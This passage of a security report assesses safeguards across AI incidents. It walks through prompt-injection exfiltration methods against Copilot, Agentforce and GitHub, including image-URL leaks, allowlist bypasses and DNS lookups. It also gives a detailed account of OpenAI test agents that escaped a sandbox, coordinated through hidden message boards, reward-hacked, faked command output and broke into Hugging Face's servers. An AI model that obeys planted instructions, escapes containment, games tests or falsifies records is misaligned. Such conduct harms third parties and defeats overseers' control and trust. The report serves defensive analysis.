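Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how the Trivy scanner exposed LiteLLM's release credentials. LiteLLM ran every step of its build in one environment that also contained these long-lived credentials. It also fetched Trivy without specifying a version, so the build picked up a compromised copy. A scanner needs to read code but not to publish it, so least privilege would have prevented the unauthorised release. LiteLLM has since separated the build steps and begun to replace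 the stored credentials with ones that exist only during a release. It is unclear whether short-lived credentials alone would have prevented the attack, because the company has not said how long the attacker held the token before using it.

Accounts of the exposure differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Kodathala repeats a figure of about 47,000 downloads in three hours. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the library during a window of more than five hours that day to check their systems.

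Egress filtering, which lets a server contact only approved addresses, would have protected some victims in this case. The program sent stolen credentials to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's but did not belong to it, and a filter would have blocked the transfer. However, developers' laptops rarely have such a filter. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) also reports that the malicious version could spread within a company's server clusters, and a filter at the edge of the network does not stop that spread.

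### Pinned versions and approval by content

A developer who pins a component specifies one exact version, and the installer ignores newer ones. A stricter pin also records a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. The installer rejects a file with a different hash even if its name and version number match.

Pinning an earlier version would have protected existing users in the Nx, postmark-mcp and LiteLLM cases. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official server image, which pinned its components, were not affected. However, LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy, and its own users made the same mistake when they installed LiteLLM without specifying a version.

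Developers must update eventually, so pinning a version mostly delays the update. LiteLLM plans to wait before adopting new versions of the components it uses. Waiting one day would have avoided the malicious Nx and LiteLLM releases, because others discovered them within hours. Users of postmark-mcp would have had to wait until somebody read the new code, and after 15 clean versions they had little reason to check it.

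Tying approval to a component's content addresses that problem more directly. A company approves a tool with a particular fingerprint, and any change to the file cancels the approval until someone reviews it again. This would have kept the postmark-mcp update that stole email from running under an earlier approval, though a reviewer would still have had to notice the one added line.

Checking where a component came from gives limited protection. The malicious Nx versions lacked the signed record of origin that genuine releases carried. Its absence helped Nx's staff recognise them, but npm installed them anyway. The altered Amazon Q extension would have passed even a strict check of origin, because Amazon's own release process had built it.

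### Whether these failures are specific to agents

Most of these failures are not specific to AI agents. Thieves stole connection and publishing tokens from software companies long before those companies sold agents, and the weaknesses at Salesloft, AWS, Nx and LiteLLM would have been just as serious in a product without a language model. These cases support the access view, although much of the neglected access belonged to build systems rather than agents.

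Agents add to the risk from add-ons mainly because their owners install tools from strangers and give those tools access to email, databases and cloud accounts. Koi argues that tools for agents differ from ordinary packages because an agent uses them hundreds of times without checking whether something is wrong. But an ordinary program that sends invoices through a mail library doesn't check either, and the same line of code would have copied its mail too.

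Agents played a more distinctive role at METR and in the Nx attack. The METR attacker could get a key by asking an agent for it in plain language, and the Nx attacker could use an agent already on the victim's computer to recognize sensitive files. If the models had refused these requests, both thefts would have been less convenient, but the attackers' access would have remained in place. The METR attacker controlled agents on a server that held the key, and the Nx script could search without any agent. When Kodathala tested 15 models on eight other attacks, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100% among the models that completed the evaluation.

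### Verdicts

Rotation here includes replacing a key after someone discovers a theft, so several of the rotation verdicts are "reduced". No customer suffered harm in the Amazon Q case, so its verdicts concern the release of the altered extension. Two of them are undetermined because AWS has not said how the token left its build service or how soon anyone could have noticed the unauthorised change.

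| Case | Did an agent act? | Least privilege | Credential rotation | Egress filtering | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | No | Reduced | Reduced | Not prevented | Reduced |
| METR's API key | Yes | Reduced | Reduced | Not prevented | Reduced |
| Amazon Q | No | Prevented | Not prevented | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Nx | Yes | Prevented | Reduced | Not prevented | Detected only |
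| postmark-mcp | Yes | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Detected only |
| LiteLLM | No | Prevented | Undetermined | Reduced | Detected only |

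## Hidden instructions that leak data

In the credential thefts, egress filtering would clearly have protected only some of LiteLLM's users. It should work better against prompt injection. The attacker usually wants the agent to send private data out, so a filter that blocks unknown addresses could stop the theft even after the agent has obeyed the planted text. Researchers demonstrated four such attacks on shipped products in 2025, but nobody has reported that any of them harmed a customer. In the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, 62 of the 72 harmful incidents involved no attacker. The four cases are therefore evidence of how the safeguards work, but not of how much harm they would prevent.

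### How the attack works

The agent reads text that an attacker planted, uses its user's rights to fetch private data, and sends that data somewhere the attacker can read it. These steps match Willison's three dangerous capabilities, and blocking any one of them stops the theft.

The last step is possible even for an assistant that cannot send email. Many assistants display their answers in a browser, and those answers can include images. To show an image, the browser requests it from the address given in the answer. If the assistant has written private data into that address, whoever runs the server receives the data with the request, and the user doesn't have to click anything.

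Web developers already defend against unwanted requests of this kind with a content security policy. This is a list, sent with a web page, of the addresses from which the browser may load images and other content. It is a form of egress filtering done in the browser instead of at the edge of the network. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3*, the standard that defines these lists, describes them as a way to reduce the harm from malicious content, not as a replacement for checking input.

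| Safeguard | Reading planted text | Fetching private data | Sending data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Blocks it only if the agent can do without outside content | Blocks data the task doesn't need | Blocks it if the task needs no way to send or publish |
| Credential rotation | No effect | No effect | No effect, but a leaked key stops working sooner |
| Egress filtering | Blocks pages at unapproved addresses, but not incoming mail | No effect | Blocks unapproved addresses |
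| Logging | Records it | Records it | Records it, usually too late to stop it |

### Four demonstrated attacks

#### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using its user's email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an email from a stranger could make Copilot leak this data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the email was worded as if its instructions were for the human recipient, so Microsoft's injection detector let it through. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. Its answer contained an image whose address included sensitive data.

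Microsoft had two defences against this last step. It removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed some ways of writing them. It also had an allowlist of sites that images could load from, which blocked the attacker's server. But the list included Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch content from any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the data on to the attacker.

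Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Willison (2025) adds that a dozen other products had already had similar leaks.

Ravia writes that, as far as Aim's researchers know, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But according to Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page, customers can restrict sensitive documents with data-loss labels or stop Copilot from using external email. Excluding external email would have blocked the attack at the start, but few companies would have done so without knowing about the flaw, because many employees want Copilot to summarise messages from customers and suppliers. Labelling the most sensitive documents is a more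 ordinary precaution, and it would have reduced what Copilot could leak.

#### ForcedLeak

Agentforce is Salesforce's agent for sales and customer service. Many companies have a web form that puts enquiries directly into their Salesforce records. In July 2025, the security company Noma found that a stranger could plant instructions for the agent in such a form. *ForcedLeak*, Noma's account reposted by Nytro (2025), reports that when an employee asked Agentforce to deal with the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions, looked up the email addresses of sales contacts and put them in the URL of an image.

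Salesforce also had an allowlist, but one domain on it had expired. Noma bought that domain for $5 and could then receive the data there. The list also allowed every address under Amazon's main cloud domain, where anyone can rent space, so renewing the expired domain might not have stopped a determined attacker.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce has since recovered the domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of trusted URLs for its agents' output. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned administrators to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the company had also made its agents ask for confirmation in August before actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. That change would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because displaying an image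 is not one of the listed actions.

Salesforce declined to tell The Register (2025) whether anyone had abused the flaw or obtained sensitive data, so it is unknown whether any customer was harmed.

#### CamoLeak

GitHub Copilot Chat answers developers' questions about code. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that in June 2025 a researcher hid instructions in the description of a proposed code change. The researcher used a type of comment that GitHub hides from readers but Copilot could read. When another user asked about the change, Copilot followed the instructions with that user's permissions, which included access to private repositories. In the demonstration, it leaked the description of an undisclosed security flaw. The researcher also got it to search a user's code for a cloud access key and send out what it found.

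GitHub's allowlist was the strictest of the three described so far. The browser could load images only from domains that GitHub owned, and outside images had to pass through GitHub's proxy. The proxy fetched an image only if GitHub had signed its address, so an attacker could not make up a new address containing stolen data. The researcher instead had GitHub sign a set of addresses in advance, none containing private data, and leaked the data through the order in which Copilot displayed the images.

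GitHub turned off all images in Copilot Chat and reported the flaw fixed as of 14 August. Legit Security mentions no victims, but it doesn't say whether it looked for any, so its account is weaker evidence that there were none than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak.

#### GitHub's connection for agents

GitHub publishes a Model Context Protocol server that lets agents work with a user's repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test with a developer who had both public and private repositories. Anyone on GitHub can report a problem in a public repository, and the researchers used this to post a report containing instructions for the agent. When the developer asked the agent to look at the open reports, it followed the instructions, read the private repositories and published what it found in the public one, including the developer's salary.

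The test did not use an address allowlist, but one would not have helped because the planted text, the private data and the public page were all on GitHub, which the agent had to contact to do its work. The application asked the user to confirm each action by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose to allow every action.

Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot fix the problem by changing its server alone, because the server carried out valid requests from an authorised agent. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes a proposed optional filter that would show the agent only contributions from people with permission to change the repository. The filter would also prevent the agent from seeing many useful reports submitted by the public. The software company Tessl knew of no active attack when it wrote about the flaw.

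A token that covered only the public repository would have stopped this leak, because the agent didn't need private access to read that repository's open reports. Invariant Labs recommends narrow access but considers fixed tokens too rigid for many agents. It also suggests limiting the agent to one repository per session, and it sells software that can enforce this limit.

### Why an approved address can still leak data

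An allowlist checks only where data is sent, so it prevents leaks only if data sent to an approved address stays with people the operator trusts. In EchoLeak and CamoLeak, a trusted service forwarded requests to a server outside the list. In ForcedLeak, a stranger could buy an approved domain. On GitHub, anyone can read what an agent publishes in a public repository.

The same problem affects lists of approved commands. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly exempted a simple network test. The test first looked up a domain name, and an agent following planted instructions could put private data in that name, so the lookup would send the data out.

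Adding a filter helps more where an operator has none. The same paper describes planted text that entered the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app and made the app send every later conversation to the attacker's server through an invisible image. The app could contact any server, so an ordinary allowlist would have blocked that route. To get around the list, an attacker would have needed to find a forwarding service or an expired domain. Ravia and the CamoLeak researcher both describe this kind of search as slow, although an attacker needs to succeed only once.

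Reddy and Gujral rate eight defences against an attack like EchoLeak. They expect that a strict allowlist, or a proxy that accepts only signed addresses, would stop the data from leaving. They ran no experiments, so these ratings are theoretical, and CamoLeak did get past a signed proxy. The proxy they propose would also make signatures expire, which might have defeated the CamoLeak method if the signatures lasted only a few minutes. GitHub's decision to remove images is easier to rely on because it closes off that way of sending data entirely, though it is less convenient for users.

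### The confused deputy

In these attacks, the permission checks worked as designed. Copilot's user was allowed to read the internal documents, and Copilot was allowed to read them for that user. Although the request came from an attacker, the checks established only whose permissions the agent was using, not whether that person wanted the data.

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. In Hardy's example, a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, had permission to write to a protected directory to keep usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing records. Ravia makes a similar comparison for EchoLeak, in which an email with no access rights reached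 protected data through a model that had them.

Hardy's solution was to make each request carry the authority of the person making it. An agent acting on a stranger's email could then use only the stranger's rights, which do not include reading the company's files. But this would require knowing which text prompted the action. Database developers solved a related problem by sending commands and users' data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model, however, receives the user's request, the email and the documents as one stream of text, and nobody can reliably tell from its output which passage caused it.

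### How data-flow tracking works

Data-flow tracking, the information flow control that the engineering researchers propose, avoids that question by assuming the worst. It restricts where a record's contents may go after the agent has read them, and software outside the model enforces the restriction. Suppose a sales agent receives an enquiry with planted instructions:

1. The agent opens the enquiry, and the tracking software labels the text "outside source".
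2. The agent follows the planted instructions and opens another customer's record. The user has the right to see it, so the database allows this, and the software labels the record "confidential".
3. The model writes a reply. The software cannot tell which parts of its input the model used, so it gives the reply both labels.
4. The agent tries to send the reply to an outside address. A rule forbids sending confidential data outside the company, so the software refuses.

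The rule applies even if the destination is on an allowlist. It also applies if the model has translated, shortened or encoded the data, because the label depends on what the model read before writing, not on the wording of the result. Software that scans outgoing text for passwords or names can miss data altered in these ways. But the tracker must check every route by which data can leave. In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser displayed an answer, so a tracker that checked only the agent's tool calls would have missed it.

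The same caution blocks legitimate work. If a customer asks when an order will arrive, the agent has to read that customer's record to answer, so the reply is labelled "confidential". The owner needs an exception that lets the agent send customers information from their own records. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls such exceptions declassification and notes that authorising them safely has long been difficult. A person could approve each one, but an agent that handles hundreds of enquiries would then create hundreds of approval requests.

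CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is an early design of this kind for agents. One model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any outside text. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks the data and checks each action against security rules. Planted text can still corrupt a value the program uses, but it cannot add a new step. The design suits tasks the model can plan in advance. It works less well when a user asks the agent to fix whatever problems people have reported, because the agent has to read the reports before it knows what to do.

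Later work tries to make tracking easier to add to existing agents. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, which runs in a gateway between an agent and its tools. Someone labels each tool by whether it reads or writes confidential data, and the gateway keeps one label for the whole session. In the GitHub case, reading public reports marks the session as public. The gateway then blocks the agent from opening a private repository, so the private data never reaches the model.

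Because SAMOS is simple, it would also block some legitimate work, such as consulting a developer's private notes while fixing a publicly reported bug. Ntousakis suggests using a second agent in a separate session for this. People also have to label the tools by hand, and there are only two levels of confidentiality. One GitHub tool reads both public and private files, so its developers would have to split it in two or make it report which kind it had opened. Ntousakis validates the design only on the GitHub attack, and that test doesn't show how much ordinary work SAMOS would interrupt. In Wang and colleagues' reruns, five models caused no harm with data-flow tracking in place, which is encouraging.

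Reddy and Gujral propose a simpler approximation, in which an assistant answers from internal sources by default and uses outside material only when the user explicitly asks for it. They write that EchoLeak would then fail by design, but in a table they rate the measure as insufficient to stop the leak by itself. Both could be right, because a question about an internal project would no longer bring in the stranger's email, but a request to summarise recent mail still would.

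### Whether this is ordinary hygiene

Supporters of the access view can fairly say that part of the remedy is ordinary security work that requires no understanding of language models. Companies have long limited tokens to one repository, renewed their domains and restricted the addresses a web page may load content from. Switching off images is also a routine configuration change.

Data-flow tracking is harder to classify, but it belongs with agent-specific engineering. Security researchers have studied it for decades in operating systems and programming languages, but few companies used it for office software in 2025, so it fails the test of common practice. An administrator also couldn't simply turn it on, because someone must write the labels, rules and exceptions for each agent. Software that enforces a limit of one repository per session is also agent-specific engineering, whereas a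 token limited to one repository is ordinary least privilege.

These attacks also depended on the model following instructions planted by an outsider. Invariant Labs used Claude 4 Opus, which it considered highly aligned at the time, and the model still followed fairly simple planted instructions. Newer models resist such instructions more often. If a model ignored all of them, the other defences would be unnecessary against this kind of attack, but an operator cannot confirm this by reading a permission list.

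### Verdicts

These verdicts concern demonstrated leaks, since none of the four cases has a documented victim. Least privilege would have stopped the leak through GitHub's agent connection if the user had issued a token for the task instead of one for all their work. In the other three cases, it would have limited the loss to data that the user or agent needed. Rotating credentials would have helped only with the access keys that CamoLeak could expose, not with the source code.

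ForcedLeak counts as preventable by egress filtering because a properly maintained allowlist would have blocked the expired domain. In EchoLeak and CamoLeak, data got out even though the allowlists blocked unapproved addresses as intended.

Logging would have helped investigators trace the leaks but would not have stopped them. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source, so the user had little reason to report anything. Varonis, a data-security company, notes that ForcedLeak could avoid alerts on outbound traffic because the domain was on the approved list.

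| Case | Least privilege | Credential rotation | Egress filtering | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Reduced | Not prevented | Not prevented | Detected only |
| ForcedLeak | Reduced | Not prevented | Prevented | Detected only |
| CamoLeak | Reduced | Reduced | Not prevented | Detected only |
| GitHub MCP | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Detected only |

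## The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a network it meant to keep closed and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. No outsider had planted instructions for the agents. The record is unusually detailed. OpenAI's post-mortem runs to 37 pages and an outside analysis to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside analysis is by Wijk and colleagues, one of whom came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

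### The test and its closed network

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task identifies a software weakness that the agent must use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI runs the test to find the limits of a model's hacking ability, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to persist and collaborate. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

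Each agent worked in its own sandbox without a direct internet connection. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service it ran internally. Artifactory was connected to the internet so that it could fetch packages, and it kept copies of them.

### From a note in May to the outage of 4 July

The behaviour began in training. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not reach from its sandbox. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others soon found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating through the service.

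By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around that time. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw to turn ordinary access to Artifactory into administrator access. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. OpenAI's responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and the message board, and decided the run could continue.

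Heavy use by the agents brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. While investigating the outage, responders found user accounts that agents had created and programs they had installed. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

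Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined. Later that day they started a new message board, this time writing messages in folder names. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had put online. Willison quotes Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, who told Reuters that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code there. The agents used the application as a base for the rest of the attack.

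On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to return some of their own secrets when they processed it. About eleven and a half hours later, agents could run commands on those servers. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator-level control in several of the company's server clusters.

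The agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they read was solutions to hacking tests, stored in five datasets. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. A large share of them had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including every agent that Wijk and colleagues identified as a main coordinator of the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs but don't know what it was, so chance may have limited the damage.

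### How the companies connected the two cases

Hugging Face said in its first public notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous agent system had attacked it and that it did not know which model the system used. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff used an open model on their own machines. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

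Meanwhile, agents were still attacking OpenAI's internal network. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials, and the same day agents gained full control of a research cluster. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July, eight days after the agents lost access to Hugging Face.

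### Whether repairing one link would have been enough

#### The shared credential

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a login for Artifactory. Agents could use it to write and read notes without exploiting any flaw, and in June they began their administrator takeover with it. Sharing the login violated least privilege, since normal practice is to give each workload its own login with only the access it needs.

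OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared login on 5 and 6 July, but this did not break the chain of events. On 8 July, agents set up the second message board through requests that needed no login. Wijk and colleagues found that posting to it took only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and that Artifactory does not appear to be built to hide one user's activity from another. Researchers have since rerun the message-board step under controlled conditions.

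#### The package service

Egress filtering was in place and blocked direct connections. On 9 July an agent that had broken out of its sandbox into the surrounding machine tried to contact the internet, and OpenAI's network controls stopped it. The agent then went through Artifactory, much as the data in EchoLeak left through an approved service.

OpenAI had no equally strict limit on Artifactory's own connections. A package service needs to contact package stores, not any website an agent names, and companies commonly restrict servers to the connections they need. That restriction would have blocked access to the Modal application and to the public web tools the agents used to relay their requests.

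It might still have left Hugging Face reachable. An AI company has good reason to let its researchers fetch models and datasets from there, and OpenAI has not published the list of sources that Artifactory needed. Some research workloads also had supervised access to web pages, and in May agents used that access to contact Hugging Face with tokens they had found.

Fixing Artifactory's known flaws would have achieved less than cutting its connection to the outside. OpenAI blocked the June flaw before the tests resumed, but agents then got out through one that nobody had known about. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for the repaired version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. An operator who fixes flaws one at a time has to find each one before the agents do. A flaw in the package service is much less useful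 to the agents if the service has no route to the outside.

Of the possible safeguards, this rule was the most likely to have stopped the intrusion by itself. But it would have needed protection from the agents, because on 19 July they obtained cloud credentials that let them create new connections between OpenAI's research systems and the internet.

#### Tokens left in public

The 14 tokens still worked because nobody had replaced them after they appeared in a public dataset. Rotating these credentials was the responsibility of Hugging Face's users, whom OpenAI could not control. The tokens mattered because an agent needs an account to upload a dataset. Agents also tried to create their own accounts, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had seen none succeed.

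If none of those tokens had worked on 10 July, the attack would have stalled at that point. No single token owner could have ensured this, because the agents needed only one working token and had also found six others on 26 May. Hugging Face was better placed to help because it could search public uploads for working tokens and cancel them all. Even then, the agents would have kept looking for another way in, and they had days to do it.

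#### The alert of 27 June

Logging was also in place and raised an alert two weeks before the intrusion, but the response failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the early alert as a central finding of OpenAI's report.

Stopping that run would probably not have been enough. OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests after the outage, when it had better evidence than on 27 June, and new agents escaped within hours of the restart. The late May observation could have been more useful because it included internet access. If the responders had known in July that agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory, they would have had a strong reason to cut Artifactory's internet connection before restarting the tests. The alerts could have prevented the intrusion only if they had led the responders to cut that connection.

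#### Weaknesses at Hugging Face

Hugging Face wrote in its timeline that "The individual weaknesses were familiar" and that a capable human could have exploited them. The weaknesses it named were unsafe processing of datasets, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. Narrower permissions would have made it much harder for the agents to move into several clusters from the server that processed their dataset, though they would not have kept the agents off that server. Credentials that expired within an hour or so would also have slowed the agents, but replacing them weekly would have made little difference because the attack spread overnight.

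A fast alert could have given Hugging Face up to about eleven and a half hours to respond, the time between the first leak of its secrets and the first command the agents ran on its servers. It was a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

According to Willison's notes on OpenAI's talk about the incident, OpenAI also had service accounts with more permissions than they needed, and agents spread through its research systems partly by using those accounts.

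### Why the agents left their tasks

#### Reward hacking

Reward hacking develops during reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training therefore strengthens any shortcut that scores well. OpenAI illustrates this with an old experiment in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets for points and never finished the race.

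The recent examples are more elaborate. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high score. In another, an agent could not set the time on a social media post as instructed, so it gave itself full control of the computer and used that to change the time.

OpenAI reviewed the research model's training records and found that this kind of probing became more common over one training run. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level in that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI also trained the model during the weeks when the first message board and the internet route were working, so the model kept what it had learned even after rebuilding Artifactory erased the agents' notes.

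#### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents were also more likely to find and use the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

Some of those tasks may be extremely hard rather than impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI's models never solved 22%, so either the estimate is too high or models had passed some impossible tasks in unintended ways. Either way, OpenAI had given persistent agents a large budget and no accepted way to report that a task could not be done. Removing or marking the broken tasks, which is a change to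 test design rather than to security or training, would have taken away much of the pressure to cheat.

#### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The two investigations give different motives. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that most of them wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Within hours of starting the second message board, agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But the published description of the test led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the flag, so they set out to get past that check by deception.

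Wijk and colleagues have better evidence on the agents' motives. They used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour, but did not have time to check its work closely. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scoring program for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. OpenAI's version of the test had no check that would have rejected the calculated flags. The agents could have submitted them for full marks, so the attack gained them nothing.

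#### Agents that knew and carried on

About 1,200 agents used the second message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the weakness named in each task, and many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. A few refused. One wrote: "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

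Messages from other agents overcame some of the hesitation. OpenAI describes an agent that held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as permission. This resembles prompt injection because the agent followed text from a source with no authority over it, although no human attacker wrote the text. Software that tracks where an instruction came from, as the engineering researchers propose, would also be relevant here.

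The accounts also differ on whether agents falsified their records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues report that about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained faked command output. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record, but neither account explains this. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but an operator who relies on logs to reconstruct an incident still has to keep them where the agent cannot change them.

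### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. It showed that customers' scaffolding and standing instructions can cut this tendency more than a hundredfold. This is the most direct evidence that conduct made a difference.

The finding is preliminary. OpenAI has not published the number of runs or the starting rate, and its use of "can" suggests the figure is a favourable result rather than an average. OpenAI credits ChatGPT's set-up in one place and the set-up of Codex, its coding agent, in another. It also changed the scaffolding and the instructions together, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. OpenAI designed the test after it knew which behaviour to look for.

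Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about 7 of the 700 would have remained. One agent started the message board, and one found the tokens. But the agents relied heavily on each other's discoveries, so 7 of them might well have achieved much less than a hundredth of what 700 did.

### Whether security and alignment both failed

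OpenAI concluded that the intrusion was a failure of alignment as much as of security. This is well supported as a claim about causes, because fixing either failure would have prevented the intrusion, as at Replit. The agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a network with no way out, and they would have had no reason to look for a way out if they had stopped when a task proved impossible.

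The phrase "as much as" is a judgment about blame, and OpenAI has an interest in how people divide that blame. OpenAI stresses that the main model was a research prototype, that the flaws in Artifactory were previously unknown, and that its products have protections the test lacked, all of which is reassuring to customers. It also calls the event an outlier arising from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

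That description is too mild, because although the exact combination of events may have been rare, the behaviours behind it were not. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Test agents from other developers also entered real systems in 2026.

OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. Fortune reports that it asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the official start, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the analysis before publication. The investigators could not run the research model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts,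 although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.

Outsiders have confirmed what the agents did and wrote during the attack, but OpenAI is the only source for the rise in probing during training, the hundredfold reduction and the claim that monitoring would have raised the alarm in time. That last claim is about the monitoring system OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the incident. OpenAI's admissions deserve more trust than these claims, since a company gains little by disclosing that its staff saw the message board in May and let a run continue in June.

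For an operator, fixing the network is more practical than retraining the model. OpenAI could have cut Artifactory's connection in July with methods it already had, but it could not have retrained the model in the two days before the tests resumed, and it did not yet know that it needed to. Cutting the connection would have worked only if the agents found no other way out, though, and they were looking for one the whole time.

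### What the companies changed

Hugging Face closed the routes by which a dataset could run code, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the credentials the agents had taken. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the agents' research environment and now runs high-risk work there in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. These are ordinary safeguards, applied more strictly than most companies would need.

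Other changes concern the model. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. It already did some monitoring of this kind, but not in these tests. When an alert is in the most severe category, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

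OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested the new safeguards. OpenAI has not published results showing how well the new training works.

### Verdicts

The verdicts cover both companies' safeguards and concern the harm to Hugging Face. Least privilege is rated "reduced" because of the broad access inside Hugging Face, not OpenAI's shared login. Credential rotation is rated "reduced" because replacing the leaked tokens would have closed one way in, and shorter-lived keys would have slowed the spread. Egress filtering is undetermined because a normal list of approved addresses for Artifactory might have included Hugging Face. Logging is rated "reduced" because Hugging Face had hours on 11 July when a prompt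 response could have stopped the attack at its first server.

| Case | Least privilege | Credential rotation | Egress filtering | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Reduced | Reduced | Undetermined | Reduced |

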